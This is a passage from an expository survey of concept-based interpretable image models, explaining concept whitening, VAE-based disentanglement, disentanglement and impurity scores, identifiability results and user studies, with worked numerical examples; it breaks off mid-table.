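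On CUB, this raised the concept accuracy of a jointly trained concept bottleneck model from 93.2% to 96.4%. But the formula separates only the two values of one concept, present and absent. It doesn't compare different concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". All the concepts share the same features, so two birds that agree on 100 concepts and disagree on 12 are pulled both together and apart. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou suggest that future work could examine which concepts should be orthogonal.

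### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) constrains the activations directly. Its two-step module replaces a normalisation layer in an ordinary image network.

The first step, whitening, subtracts the average representation μ and multiplies the result by a matrix W:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Σ, the covariance matrix of the representations, records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. After whitening, every number has a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0. Whitening turns an elongated cloud of points into a round one by shrinking its long directions and stretching its short ones.

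A round cloud stays round when it is rotated, so many sets of axes satisfy these conditions. The second step uses this freedom to give the axes a meaning. For each concept, the researchers supply labelled example images. The module then looks for the rotation that maximises

the sum over concepts j of the average of qⱼ · ψ(z) over the example images of concept j

where qⱼ is the axis assigned to concept j, and all axes must remain at right angles. Pictures of airplanes should then score high on the "airplane" axis. Training alternates between the two goals, with one update of the rotation for every 20 batches of ordinary training. The example images can come from a different dataset. Chen, Bei and Rudin trained networks to recognise types of scene and took the concepts, such as "airplane", "bed" and "person", from a collection of labelled objects. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point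 of the original networks.

The separation between concepts can be measured by the average cosine similarity between the representations of images of different concepts. This was 0.05 with whitening, and about 0.74 both in an ordinary network and in a network with an extra loss for classifying the concepts correctly. Learning to recognise concepts therefore did not by itself separate their representations.

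An axis may not fully capture the concept it is labelled with. When the module was near the start of the network, the images with the highest "airplane" activations showed white or grey objects on a blue background, because the early layers could not represent anything more complex. The layer also has many more axes than labelled concepts, and the rest of the network can use all of them. This means a whitened layer is not a bottleneck, and users cannot read a concept's influence from a single weight. To measure that influence, Chen, Bei and Rudin shuffle one axis's values among the images and divide the resulting loss by the original loss. A ratio near 1 means that the concept contributes little to the network's performance.

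They also concede that complete decorrelation may be too strong a requirement for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky", which often occur together. A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a network already had one perfect score a for airplanes and another, s, for sky, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The whitening method that the module uses would turn them into

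new airplane score = 1.49a − 0.75s
new sky score = 1.49s − 0.75a

The new scores are uncorrelated, but the airplane score now falls when more sky is visible. An image with a = 1 gets a new airplane score of 1.49 if its sky score s is average, and 0.75 if s is also 1. Rotating the axes can move the mixture from one score to the other but cannot remove it from both. When factors are correlated, enforcing zero correlation therefore creates the entanglement that the method is meant to prevent. Chen, Bei and Rudin propose a softer version that allows correlation within a group of related concepts but not between groups.

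### The β-VAE and total correlation

Whitening needs labelled examples to choose its axes. Other methods try to find separate factors without labels by making the activations independent. They build on the variational autoencoder, or VAE, whose encoder gives a mean and a variance for each activation instead of a single value. The decoder works from z, a random draw from the distribution with those means and variances.

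The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced, maximises the following quantity, averaged over all images x:

log p(x|z) − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much one distribution differs from another and is 0 if they are the same. Here it compares the encoder's distribution for one image, q(z|x), with a fixed reference distribution, p(z), in which the activations are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE has a larger value.

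An activation whose mean is 0 and whose variance is 1 for every image has a penalty of 0, but it gives the decoder no information about the image. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the penalty as an information bottleneck, because an activation can carry more information only if the means for different images move further apart or the variances shrink, and both increase the penalty.

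Ricky Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, show why this might separate factors. Averaged over the images, the penalty is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| mutual information | I(x; z) | how much the activations reveal about which image they came from |
| total correlation | KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d)) | how far the activations are from being independent of one another |
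| dimension-wise divergence | sum of KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)) | how far each activation's overall distribution is from the bell curve |

In these formulas, q(z) is the distribution of activations over the whole dataset. Only total correlation measures dependence between activations, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. For the bird's direction z and its square z², it is 0.64, although their ordinary correlation is 0. For the two stroke concepts, it is 0, even though one of them mixes thickness with shape.

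A large β penalises all three parts, so the model also loses information it needs to redraw the image. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts an additional γ × total correlation. Calculating this term exactly would require a pass through the entire dataset at every step, so they estimate it with a second network. This network receives real sets of activations and shuffled ones, in which each activation comes from a different image. Shuffling removes any dependence between activations, so if the second network cannot tell the sets apart, the real activations are close to independent. The β-TCVAE, from Ricky Chen and colleagues, has an equivalent objective but estimates total correlation from each batch without a second network.

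Both teams' methods balanced disentanglement and reconstruction better than the β-VAE did. In the experiments with the β-TCVAE, models with lower total correlation tended to separate the known factors better. However, the images were computer-generated shapes and faces, and the researchers had sampled the factors independently. Kim and Mnih call low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient" for meaningful disentangling, because an encoder that ignores the image also has a total correlation of zero. Later work proved that, without some form of supervision, no such method is guaranteed to find the factors people have in mind.

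As in the self-explaining network, the reconstruction term influences which factors the model learns. In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) call a concept "loud" if changing it alters the image a lot. They tested a VAE trained on pairs of images that differed in only a few factors. When the position of a shape varied widely, the model learned the other concepts much less well. A concept bottleneck model was far less affected.

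### Scoring disentanglement

If researchers know the true factors, they can measure how well the activations match them. Eastwood and Williams (2018) introduced a widely used set of scores for this, and *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives exact formulas. The method trains a probe to predict each factor from all the activations, then records how much the probe relies on each activation. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a typical procedure that trains the probe on 10,000 images and tests it on 5,000.

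The result is an importance matrix with one row per activation and one column per factor, in which every column adds up to 1. Here is an invented one for three activations and two factors:

| Activation | Thickness | Shape | Share of all importance | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |

Disentanglement measures whether an activation is important for only one factor. An activation's score is 1 minus the entropy of its row, after the row is divided by its sum. Entropy measures how evenly a quantity is spread, from 0 if it is all in one place to 1 if it is equal everywhere. With two factors, the entropy for activation 1 is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72, so its score is 0.28. The other activations are each important for a single factor and score 1. The model's score is the average of these scores, weighted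 by each activation's share of all importance, which gives 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.

Completeness measures whether a factor needs only one activation. Its formula is the same but uses the columns, with logarithms to base 3 because there are three activations. Each column splits its importance 0.8 to 0.2 between two activations, so its completeness is 0.54. A model with two identical detectors of thickness could have perfect disentanglement but low completeness.

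Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error. It has to be measured separately because the matrix shows only which activations the probe used, not how accurate its predictions were. With errors of 0.1 for thickness and 0.3 for shape, the average informativeness would be 0.8.

A representation can be highly informative without being disentangled. Suppose activation 1 is the sum of two factors and activation 2 is their difference. A person looking at either activation alone could not tell the value of either factor, but half the sum of the activations is exactly one of the factors. Eastwood and colleagues point out that even a linear probe can make perfect predictions from such an evenly mixed representation, although its disentanglement score is 0, the worst possible.

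*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes this formula. It argues that an activation should score high if it reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, but the formula gives one such activation only 0.6, because many small remainders increase entropy. With ten factors, an activation with 70% of its importance on one factor and 30% on another scores 0.73. If the 30% is spread evenly over the other nine, the score falls to 0.45, although none of the nine has much influence.

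Ricky Chen and colleagues instead propose the mutual information gap. For each factor, the gap is the difference between how much information the most informative activation and the second most informative one have about that factor, so it is large only if one activation is much more informative than all the others.

### Scores for labelled and correlated concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that these scores do not suit concept-based models with labelled concepts, for four reasons. The scores require each concept to be a single number, but concept whitening, for example, can represent a concept as a map of activations. Some of them need a program that generates images with one factor held fixed, which does not exist for photographs of birds. They can miss small amounts of extra information in continuous activations. They also penalise any dependence between concepts, although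 the labels in CUB are highly correlated.

Their alternative is the oracle impurity score, on which the self-explaining network did poorly. It starts with a purity matrix π. The entry in row i and column j shows how well a small neural network can predict label j from activation i alone. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The researchers then calculate a second matrix, π*, using the true labels in place of the activations. For k concepts, the score is

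oracle impurity = (2/k) × ‖π − π*‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1, with 0 for a perfect match.

Suppose that the true label for "black wing" predicts "black tail" with an AUC of 0.80, and the reverse. Three invented models would then score as follows:

| Model | AUC for a concept's own label | AUC for the other label | Oracle impurity |
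|---|---|---|---|
| faithful | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| extra information | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| forced decorrelation | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The faithful model scores well even though its activations are correlated. The score penalises activations that reveal either more or less about other concepts than the true labels would.

Information about a concept can also be spread over many activations, none of which predicts it well alone. The niche impurity score is meant to detect this. For each concept, it removes the activations whose correlation with the label exceeds a threshold and tests how well a classifier can predict the label from the rest. It then averages the AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score near 0.5 means that the remaining activations contain no useful information about the concepts. The score has no baseline computed from the true labels, so correlated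 concepts can raise it even if every activation is pure.

To compare the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made two artificial sets of activations for five correlated concepts. In the pure set, a present concept gets a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one gets a value between 0 and 0.05. The impure set uses the same ranges but divides each into 16 narrow bands, and the band encodes which of the other four concepts are present. A person would read both 0.96 and 0.98 as "present", but a network could recover all five concepts from either number.

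| Score (%) | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99 | 99.50 |
| mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.93 | 99.93 |
| oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.69 | 22.58 |
| niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.25 | 72.36 |

The older scores barely reflect the difference, or don't reflect it at all. The researchers built this extreme example to contain hidden information, so it shows what the scores can fail to measure rather than how often trained models behave this way.

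Among the trained models, concept bottleneck models had the lowest oracle score. Concept whitening did no better than methods that learn without concept labels, and sometimes did worse. This may be because whitening removes only linear correlation, while the network used to compute the purity matrix can also detect nonlinear relationships, such as the one between z and z².

Impurity also affected interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on pictures of simple shapes with independent concepts. The models predicted both concepts and classes with similar accuracy, but one had much higher impurity scores. Correcting randomly chosen concepts made the purer model more accurate and the other less accurate. However, the purer model used probabilities as activations and the other used logits, which require a different way of correcting concepts. The researchers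 therefore compared two logit models with predictors of different sizes, and correcting concepts again made the model with higher impurity scores less accurate.

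## Whether disentangled concepts are ones people recognise

Methods such as the FactorVAE push concept activations towards independence, and their designers hope that each activation will match a property people have a word for. Independence does not guarantee this, because many different sets of independent activations can describe the same images, and a person may be able to understand only one of them.

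### Independent axes without a meaning

Suppose that the birds in a collection differ only in size, s, and darkness, d. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A model with one activation for s and one for d would be easy to read. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (s + d)/√2
v = (s − d)/√2

The new activations also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (var(s) − var(d))/2, which is 0. For variables like these, which follow a bell curve in every direction, zero covariance also means independence. So u and v are exactly as independent as size and darkness, but they are much harder to read:

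| Bird | s | d | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| large and dark | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| large and pale | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| small and dark | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |

A reader who sees u = 0 cannot tell whether the bird is average, large and pale, or small and dark. A penalty on total correlation does not favour s and d over the rotated pair, because total correlation is zero for both. Fitting the images does not favour s and d either, since a decoder can undo the rotation in its first step and then produce the same images.

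Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem assumes at least two continuous factors, z, that are independent of one another. There are then infinitely many reversible functions f such that

- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j, so each new variable depends on all the old ones.

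A process that starts from f(z) can therefore produce the same images as one that starts from z, and with the same frequencies. A method given only the images cannot determine which process made them. If its activations match the factors in either z or f(z), they completely mix the factors in the other.

The theorem also applies to distributions other than bell curves. If size and darkness were spread evenly between 0 and 1, one could replace each value with the bell-curve value of the same rank, rotate the axes, and convert the results back. The new variables would still be independent and evenly spread, but each would mix size with darkness.

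*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), from the same group, points out that the theorem holds even with infinitely many images. The theorem only rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, though, and the commentary adds that real images may have some structure that leads a particular method to the right factors. Michal Rolínek and colleagues showed in 2019 that VAEs favour some rotations over others, with axes like those of principal component analysis, which follow the directions of greatest variation. Whether people have words for those directions depends on the data.

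### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how often existing methods succeed. They combined six methods, including the β-VAE, the FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE, with six regularisation strengths, seven datasets with known factors, and 50 random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training.

On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together accounted for 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41% or so. A poor setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one.

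A developer without labels cannot use disentanglement scores to pick the best of many models, so Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes. Reconstruction error, estimated total correlation and similar quantities did not reliably identify the better models. Settings chosen on one dataset did as well as or better than a random choice on another dataset in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the disentanglement score was also a different one.

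They also found that a regulariser can reduce the dependence it penalises while the values people look at become more dependent on one another. The FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE penalise dependence among the random draws that go into the decoder, but researchers usually take the mean of each activation as its value. As the penalty increased, the total correlation of the draws generally fell while that of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises covariance among the means.

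The study did not test interpretability with people, and Locatello and colleagues list it among the possible benefits that future work should demonstrate.

### Information that fixes the axes

The theorem concerns methods that see only separate, unlabelled images. Most replies to it supply some further information.

Pairs of images are one source of information for choosing between the original and rotated axes. Suppose two pictures show a bird of size 1 and differ only in darkness, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Only one activation changes on the original axes, but both change on the rotated axes, where u rises from 0.71 to 1.41 and v falls from 0.71 to 0. A method that assumes few factors change within a pair can therefore reject the rotated axes, even without a label for which factor changed.

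Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, describe Ada-GVAE, a method that learns from pairs of images. For each activation, it uses the KL divergence to compare the encoder's distributions for the two images. It treats the activations with the largest divergences as changed and averages the others, so that both images share them. The rest of the loss is that of a β-VAE. Researchers call this weak supervision, because the pairs provide information about the factors without labels for them. Neighbouring frames of a video could provide suitable pairs.

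Another source is an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place, recorded with each image. Suppose size and darkness both have variance 1 in spring, but size's variance rises to 4 in autumn. The covariance of u and v is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in autumn, so the rotated activations are no longer independent. Only size and darkness are independent in both seasons. Aapo Hyvärinen and colleagues proved theorems based on this idea, and Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues extended it to VAEs in 2020. Their results give conditions for identifiability, which means that the data determine the factors except for harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. The factors must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and their distributions must change enough as it varies.

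Assumptions about how the factors combine can also make them identifiable. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that independent factors are identifiable if they mix linearly and are not normally distributed. But photographs are not linear mixtures of their factors, and no similar guarantee holds for nonlinear mixtures in general.

At best, an identifiability theorem guarantees that a model recovers the factors of the generative process the theorem assumes. People may describe the same images using different factors. Kazhdan and colleagues note that annotators seldom know how an image was generated, so they label what they perceive. The labels therefore represent human concepts, which may not be the factors that generated the image.

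### When properties go together in nature

All these examples assume that the factors are independent, but the properties of real birds often aren't. Removing the correlation between properties mixes them, as with airplanes and sky in concept whitening. Suppose birds with dark wings tend to have hooked beaks, so that wing darkness w and beak curvature b, each with variance 1, have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.8 and 0.2.

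A method that looks for uncorrelated activations could therefore learn one concept for "dark wings with a hooked beak" and another for "wings darker than expected from the beak". The readable axes were one of many independent choices for size and darkness, but here they are not independent, so the method cannot choose them.

Träuble and colleagues prove a version of this for VAEs. A VAE's reference distribution treats the activations as independent. If one activation tracked wing colour and another tracked beak shape, the model would assign too high a probability to dark-winged birds with straight beaks, which are rare in the data. Activations that mix the two features avoid this error. Under the assumptions of the proof, a VAE can match the distribution of the images perfectly only if its activations are entangled.

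They then trained 4,260 models on artificial images in which they had made two factors correlated. For each pair of factors, they calculated how hard it was to separate the two using the activations, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. The averages for the correlated pairs, in models trained without labels, were:

| Dataset and correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None |
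|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Shapes3D shows coloured objects in a room, dSprites shows white shapes on a black background, and MPI3D shows objects held by a robot arm. The effect was large only on Shapes3D, where pairs of uncorrelated factors scored about 0.09. Träuble and colleagues also found that, with strong correlations, one activation typically changed both factors in the pictures along their usual trend and another changed them against it, much like the sum and difference above. Standard disentanglement scores were not enough to reveal the problem because they cover all factors at once.

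One of the entangled models could still redraw combinations it had never seen, such as a large object at a small viewing angle. It had information about both factors, but a person could not read either factor from a single activation.

Träuble and colleagues reduced the mixing with a small number of labels. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the two true factors from the two mixed activations, and used the predictions as new activations. With 100 labelled images, the score for the strongly correlated Shapes3D pair fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images worked better and often gave a perfect disentanglement score despite the correlation. But a program that controlled every factor had made these pairs so that the two images in each differed in exactly one factor, and photographs of wild birds do not come in such pairs.

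### Decorrelated digits

Decorrelation may not separate concepts, even when labels are used to assign each concept to an axis. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested this with concept whitening in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 6 to decide whether a digit was less than 4. They assigned one of the whitened layer's eight axes to the concept "is 1" and another to "is 2", and left the rest unassigned so that the network had room for the missing concept "is 3".

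Most training runs produced a good detector for only one of the two concepts, so Mahinpei and colleagues examined a run that had worked well for both and passed the three checks Chen, Bei and Rudin had used. In this run, the axes were less correlated, each assigned axis detected its concept (AUC above 0.9), and images of different concepts had less similar representations.

They then trained a second network to predict the concepts from a single axis. It could predict any of the three concepts from any of the eight axes with more than 95% accuracy. Always answering "no" would already be right about 83% of the time, since each digit makes up about a sixth of the images. Even so, the axis for "is 1" should give far less accurate predictions of whether a digit is a 2 or a 3.

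Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons. The usual check reduces each axis's map of activations across an image to a single number, which can leave out information the map contains. Uncorrelated activations can also still depend on each other, as the bird's direction and its square do.

The first reason may matter less in this network than in others. The whitened layer fed only into pooling steps, which condense each map into one number, and a linear layer, so the final prediction could use little of the maps' detail. If the whitening came earlier in a network, later layers could use all of that detail. The linear layer was also misleading, because it gave the "is 1" axis a weight of 0.874 and the "is 2" axis only 0.056, although being a 1 and being a 2 are equally good evidence that a digit is less than 4. The network presumably recognised 2s from other axes.

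If the concepts really are independent, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest penalising mutual information, which also covers nonlinear dependence. But they warn that each activation could still encode several concepts, as the rotated axes for size and darkness do. They recommend that subject experts supervise how the concepts are defined and trained.

### How many labels it takes

Kazhdan and colleagues also compared concept bottleneck models with VAEs trained on pairs of images to see how much concept information each needs. They trained an additional classifier to read the concepts from the VAEs' activations. Using dSprites and Shapes3D, they gradually reduced the share of training images with concept information.

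To predict concepts with more than 60% accuracy on average, both kinds of model needed this information for almost 40% of the images. The concept bottleneck models needed less of it than the VAEs, probably because their loss directly rewards correct concept predictions. The VAEs also have to reconstruct the image, which favours "loud" concepts that change many pixels. Colour can be loud or quiet depending on which colours appear in the data.

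The 40% figure seems hard to reconcile with the 100 labels that sufficed for Träuble and colleagues, but they used those labels only to disentangle two activations in a model that had already learned from the full set of images. Kazhdan and colleagues required all the concepts at once and trained on smaller datasets as the labels became scarcer.

They also used 500 labelled images to try to extract concepts from an ordinary network that had learned only the final task. This worked for concepts that determined the task label, but was less accurate for concepts that mattered less to the task. Training an ordinary network does little to preserve information that it doesn't need for its predictions.

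### Alignment of concepts

If independence does not give concepts a meaning, designers need another definition of what they are aiming for. Marconato, Passerini and Teso, in *GlanceNets*, propose to define interpretability as alignment between a model's concepts and those of the person using it. A learned concept is aligned if it meets two conditions:

1. It depends on only one human concept. As long as that concept stays the same, changing any other leaves the activation unchanged.
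2. The relationship is monotonic, so the activation always rises, or always falls, as the human concept increases.

The first condition is disentanglement, measured against concepts that people already have. It excludes the rotated axes, since u depends on both size and darkness. The second condition is new. Suppose that wings come in five shades and that a model gives them these activations:

| Wing shade, from pale to dark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
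|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned activation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| shuffled activation | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The shuffled activation is perfectly disentangled because it depends only on the shade. A flexible probe could recover the shade from it without error. But a person who sees it rise from 0.6 to 0.8 cannot tell whether the wings have become paler or darker without looking up the code.

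Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, explain the conditions through a game of transferring names. In the game, a person has a knob for each human concept and can watch the model's activations. They turn the knob for wing shade and see which activation moves. If only one does, and always in the same direction, they can name it "wing shade". Several activations may also respond to the same knob, because each would still have a clear name.

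This account also works for properties that are correlated in nature, because the first condition is about what happens when somebody changes one property and holds another fixed. For example, a model can be aligned with wing colour and with beak shape even if the two are correlated because the species influences both.

Alignment depends on the person. "Intraepithelial" may be an essential concept for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. The 2022 work on GlanceNets assumed that some of the factors that generate an image are concepts people understand. The later paper separates the generative factors from people's concepts. For example, a person may call an apple red and ripe without knowing the biological processes that made it look that way.

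### How GlanceNets pursue alignment

Marconato and colleagues note that the impossibility theorem also applies to alignment, since alignment includes disentanglement. They see this as a basic limitation of the self-explaining neural network. That network learns from class labels, a case the theorem does not cover, but class labels give little information about what each concept should be. GlanceNets therefore use concept labels for at least some of the training images.

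A GlanceNet is a VAE with a linear classifier. Its activations fall into two groups. The classifier uses only the first group, the concepts, while the decoder uses both groups to redraw the image. This gives the model somewhere to put details that people have no concept for. The loss amounts to

reconstruction loss + classification loss + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|y)) + γ × concept loss

The KL term is similar to the one in the β-VAE, except that each class y has its own reference distribution. The concept loss applies the sigmoid function to each activation and compares the result with the human label. Since the sigmoid always rises with its input, this loss is also lower when activations rise with the labelled concept, as the second condition requires.

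Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as hair colour. They provided concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training images. To measure alignment, they used Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score with a linear probe, which works well only if the relationship between activation and concept is close to linear.

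GlanceNets were better aligned than concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons, with similar classification accuracy in 14. The advantage was as large as 15 percentage points on dSprites and almost 8 on CelebA with full labels. But on the two artificial datasets, both kinds of model were already well aligned when only 1% of the images had labels, so the labels seem to account for most of the alignment. The CelebA tests used only the ten attributes, out of 40, that concept bottleneck models could learn well, and both kinds of model did poorly with 1% of the labels. The evaluation involved no human participants, and the score measures agreement with the dataset's labels, which may differ from a user's own concepts.

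GlanceNets also have a rejection step meant to prevent extra information from leaking into the concept activations. A GlanceNet rejects an image if its activations are far from those typical of every class or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. In one test, the models learned the concepts "4" and "5" from images of those two digits, and a classifier then used these concepts to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Leakage was about 28% for the concept bottleneck model and about 2% for the GlanceNet, on a scale where 0% means the classifier did no better than guessing and 100% means it was always right. Without the rejection step, the GlanceNet leaked about 30%. In a similar test on dSprites, leakage was 98% for the GlanceNet without rejection and 80% for the concept bottleneck model.

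The protection thus came from refusing unfamiliar images (about 85% of them in the digit test) and giving them random labels. The concepts were no purer. In their later paper, Marconato and colleagues argue that fully aligned concepts cannot leak. If so, the concepts in these tests were not fully aligned for images unlike the training data, however well they scored on familiar images.

### Objections to one concept per factor

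In *CoLiDR*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) object to the assumption that human concepts are among the factors that generate an image. CelebA has separate labels for black hair, blonde hair, wavy hair and straight hair. Two pictures with the same straight hair in different colours share something that a separate activation for each label does not express. A label such as "attractive" depends on many visible properties and on the taste of the person who applied it. They argue that training a single activation to match such a label may interfere with separating the simpler factors.

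CoLiDR first learns independent factors with a β-VAE. It then passes each factor through a separate small network and forms each human concept as a weighted sum of the outputs. In principle, a user could see which factors make up "attractive" in the model. But the β-VAE has no labels for the factors, so the impossibility theorem applies to them, and the user may see a familiar concept explained in terms of unfamiliar ones.

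Other researchers still rely on labels alone. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) count concepts as interpretable because they have been trained to match human labels, provided that designers have taken steps against leakage and other misalignment.

### People at the controls

Experiments are needed to find out whether any of this helps people. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, devised a test that closely resembles the game with the knobs, except that the knobs control the model's activations. Participants see a target image and a second image, which they try to match to the target by moving a slider for each activation. The decoder redraws the second image immediately as they move the sliders. A person who understands the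 activations should know which slider to move and in which direction.

Ross and colleagues used dSprites, handwritten digits, and Sinelines, a set of graphs that each combine a straight line with a wave. The true factors of dSprites and Sinelines are known, so they built a reference model whose five activations were exactly those factors and compared it with an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE. Digits have no known factors, so for them they compared five learned models, including a β-TCVAE and another β-TCVAE that had also learned from digit labels and had a separate control for choosing the digit.

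Fifteen people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk tested each model. On dSprites and Sinelines they had to reach 90% agreement between the images and could skip a question after 30 seconds. For digits, the limits were 75% and 45 seconds. The results for models with five sliders (six controls for the model with digit labels) were:

| Images | Model | Disentanglement score | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
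|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | true factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | true factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| digits | autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| digits | VAE | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| digits | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| digits | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
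| digits | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | 73% | 3.4 |

(InfoGAN is another method for learning separate factors without labels.)

On the artificial images, people did better with models that had higher disentanglement scores, and the differences between the autoencoder and the true factors were highly significant. This is good evidence that separating the factors helps people when those factors are simple properties such as size and position.

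The evidence from digits is weaker. The ordinary VAE, which had helped a lot on the artificial images, was hardly better than the autoencoder. People solved more questions with the β-TCVAE than with the autoencoder, but the difference could be due to chance, because the study had only 15 participants per model and ran hundreds of statistical tests. The clearest improvement came from the model with digit labels, and participants in a smaller study explained that they could just choose the number.

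In that smaller study, ten computer science students thought aloud while working with three of the digit models and wrote down what they believed each slider did. With the digit-labelled model, several students independently gave a slider a label such as "rotation" or "thickness". With the β-TCVAE, their labels included "0-1", "3-5-6" and "6-7", for sliders that gradually turned one digit into another. The activation behind such a slider may be statistically independent of the others, but people do not normally think of handwriting as varying from 6 to 7. With the autoencoder, on average only a fifth of the students could name a given slider. Nobody claimed to understand any of the digit models completely.

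One participant in the pilot study was confused by two sliders in the VAE trained on dSprites that were "moving the object in the diagonal way", much as rotated axes would. Marconato and colleagues suggest that rotated coordinates can be as intuitive as the originals when the two concepts are of the same kind, such as horizontal and vertical position. The participant's confusion is slight evidence against this, although the movement was also curved, which may have confused them more.

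Doubling the number of activations to ten made the digit models harder to understand. The students' agreement that they understood many of the digit-labelled model's sliders fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. On Mechanical Turk, however, people still solved 71% of the questions with that model, against 35% with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's figure is probably too high, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved no questions. That and other checks left only 42% of participants for the ten-slider autoencoder, compared with 88% for the digit-labelled model.

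Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task, closer to how concept-based models usually present their concepts. Participants looked at example images with low, medium and high values of one activation, and judged which group a new image belonged to. This task did not reliably separate good models from bad ones. On Sinelines, participants were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. Participants could often match images by eye without working out what the activation meant. Some of the true factors were also hard to see in still pictures. For example, a shape turned by almost 360 degrees looks the same as an unturned one.

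The sliders avoid these problems, but they require a decoder, which most concept-based models lack. They also test a different skill from the one a radiologist or birder would need. Someone who can adjust a picture to match a target by watching it change may still not know how to interpret an activation of 0.7 shown beside a photograph.

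## What a bounded activation is and what it makes easier

An activation of 0.7 is hard to interpret for anyone who does not know how high the scale goes. Boundedness addresses this part of the problem. A concept activation c is bounded if there are two fixed numbers, a and b, such that

a ≤ c(x) ≤ b for every possible input x

The usual limits are 0 and 1. The highest value seen in training is not a bound, because a new photograph could exceed it. The definition doesn't restrict which inputs get high values, so a bounded activation can still respond to the twig instead of the bird.

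### A criterion without a definition

This is the ordinary mathematical definition, since Bontempelli and colleagues leave the term undefined. In their own notation an activation can be any real number, and Koh and colleagues, whom they cite for boundedness, use a loss with no term that rewards or enforces a bound. Several of Koh and colleagues' models do not even pass bounded values to the predictor:

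| Model | Concept values the predictor receives for a new image | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|
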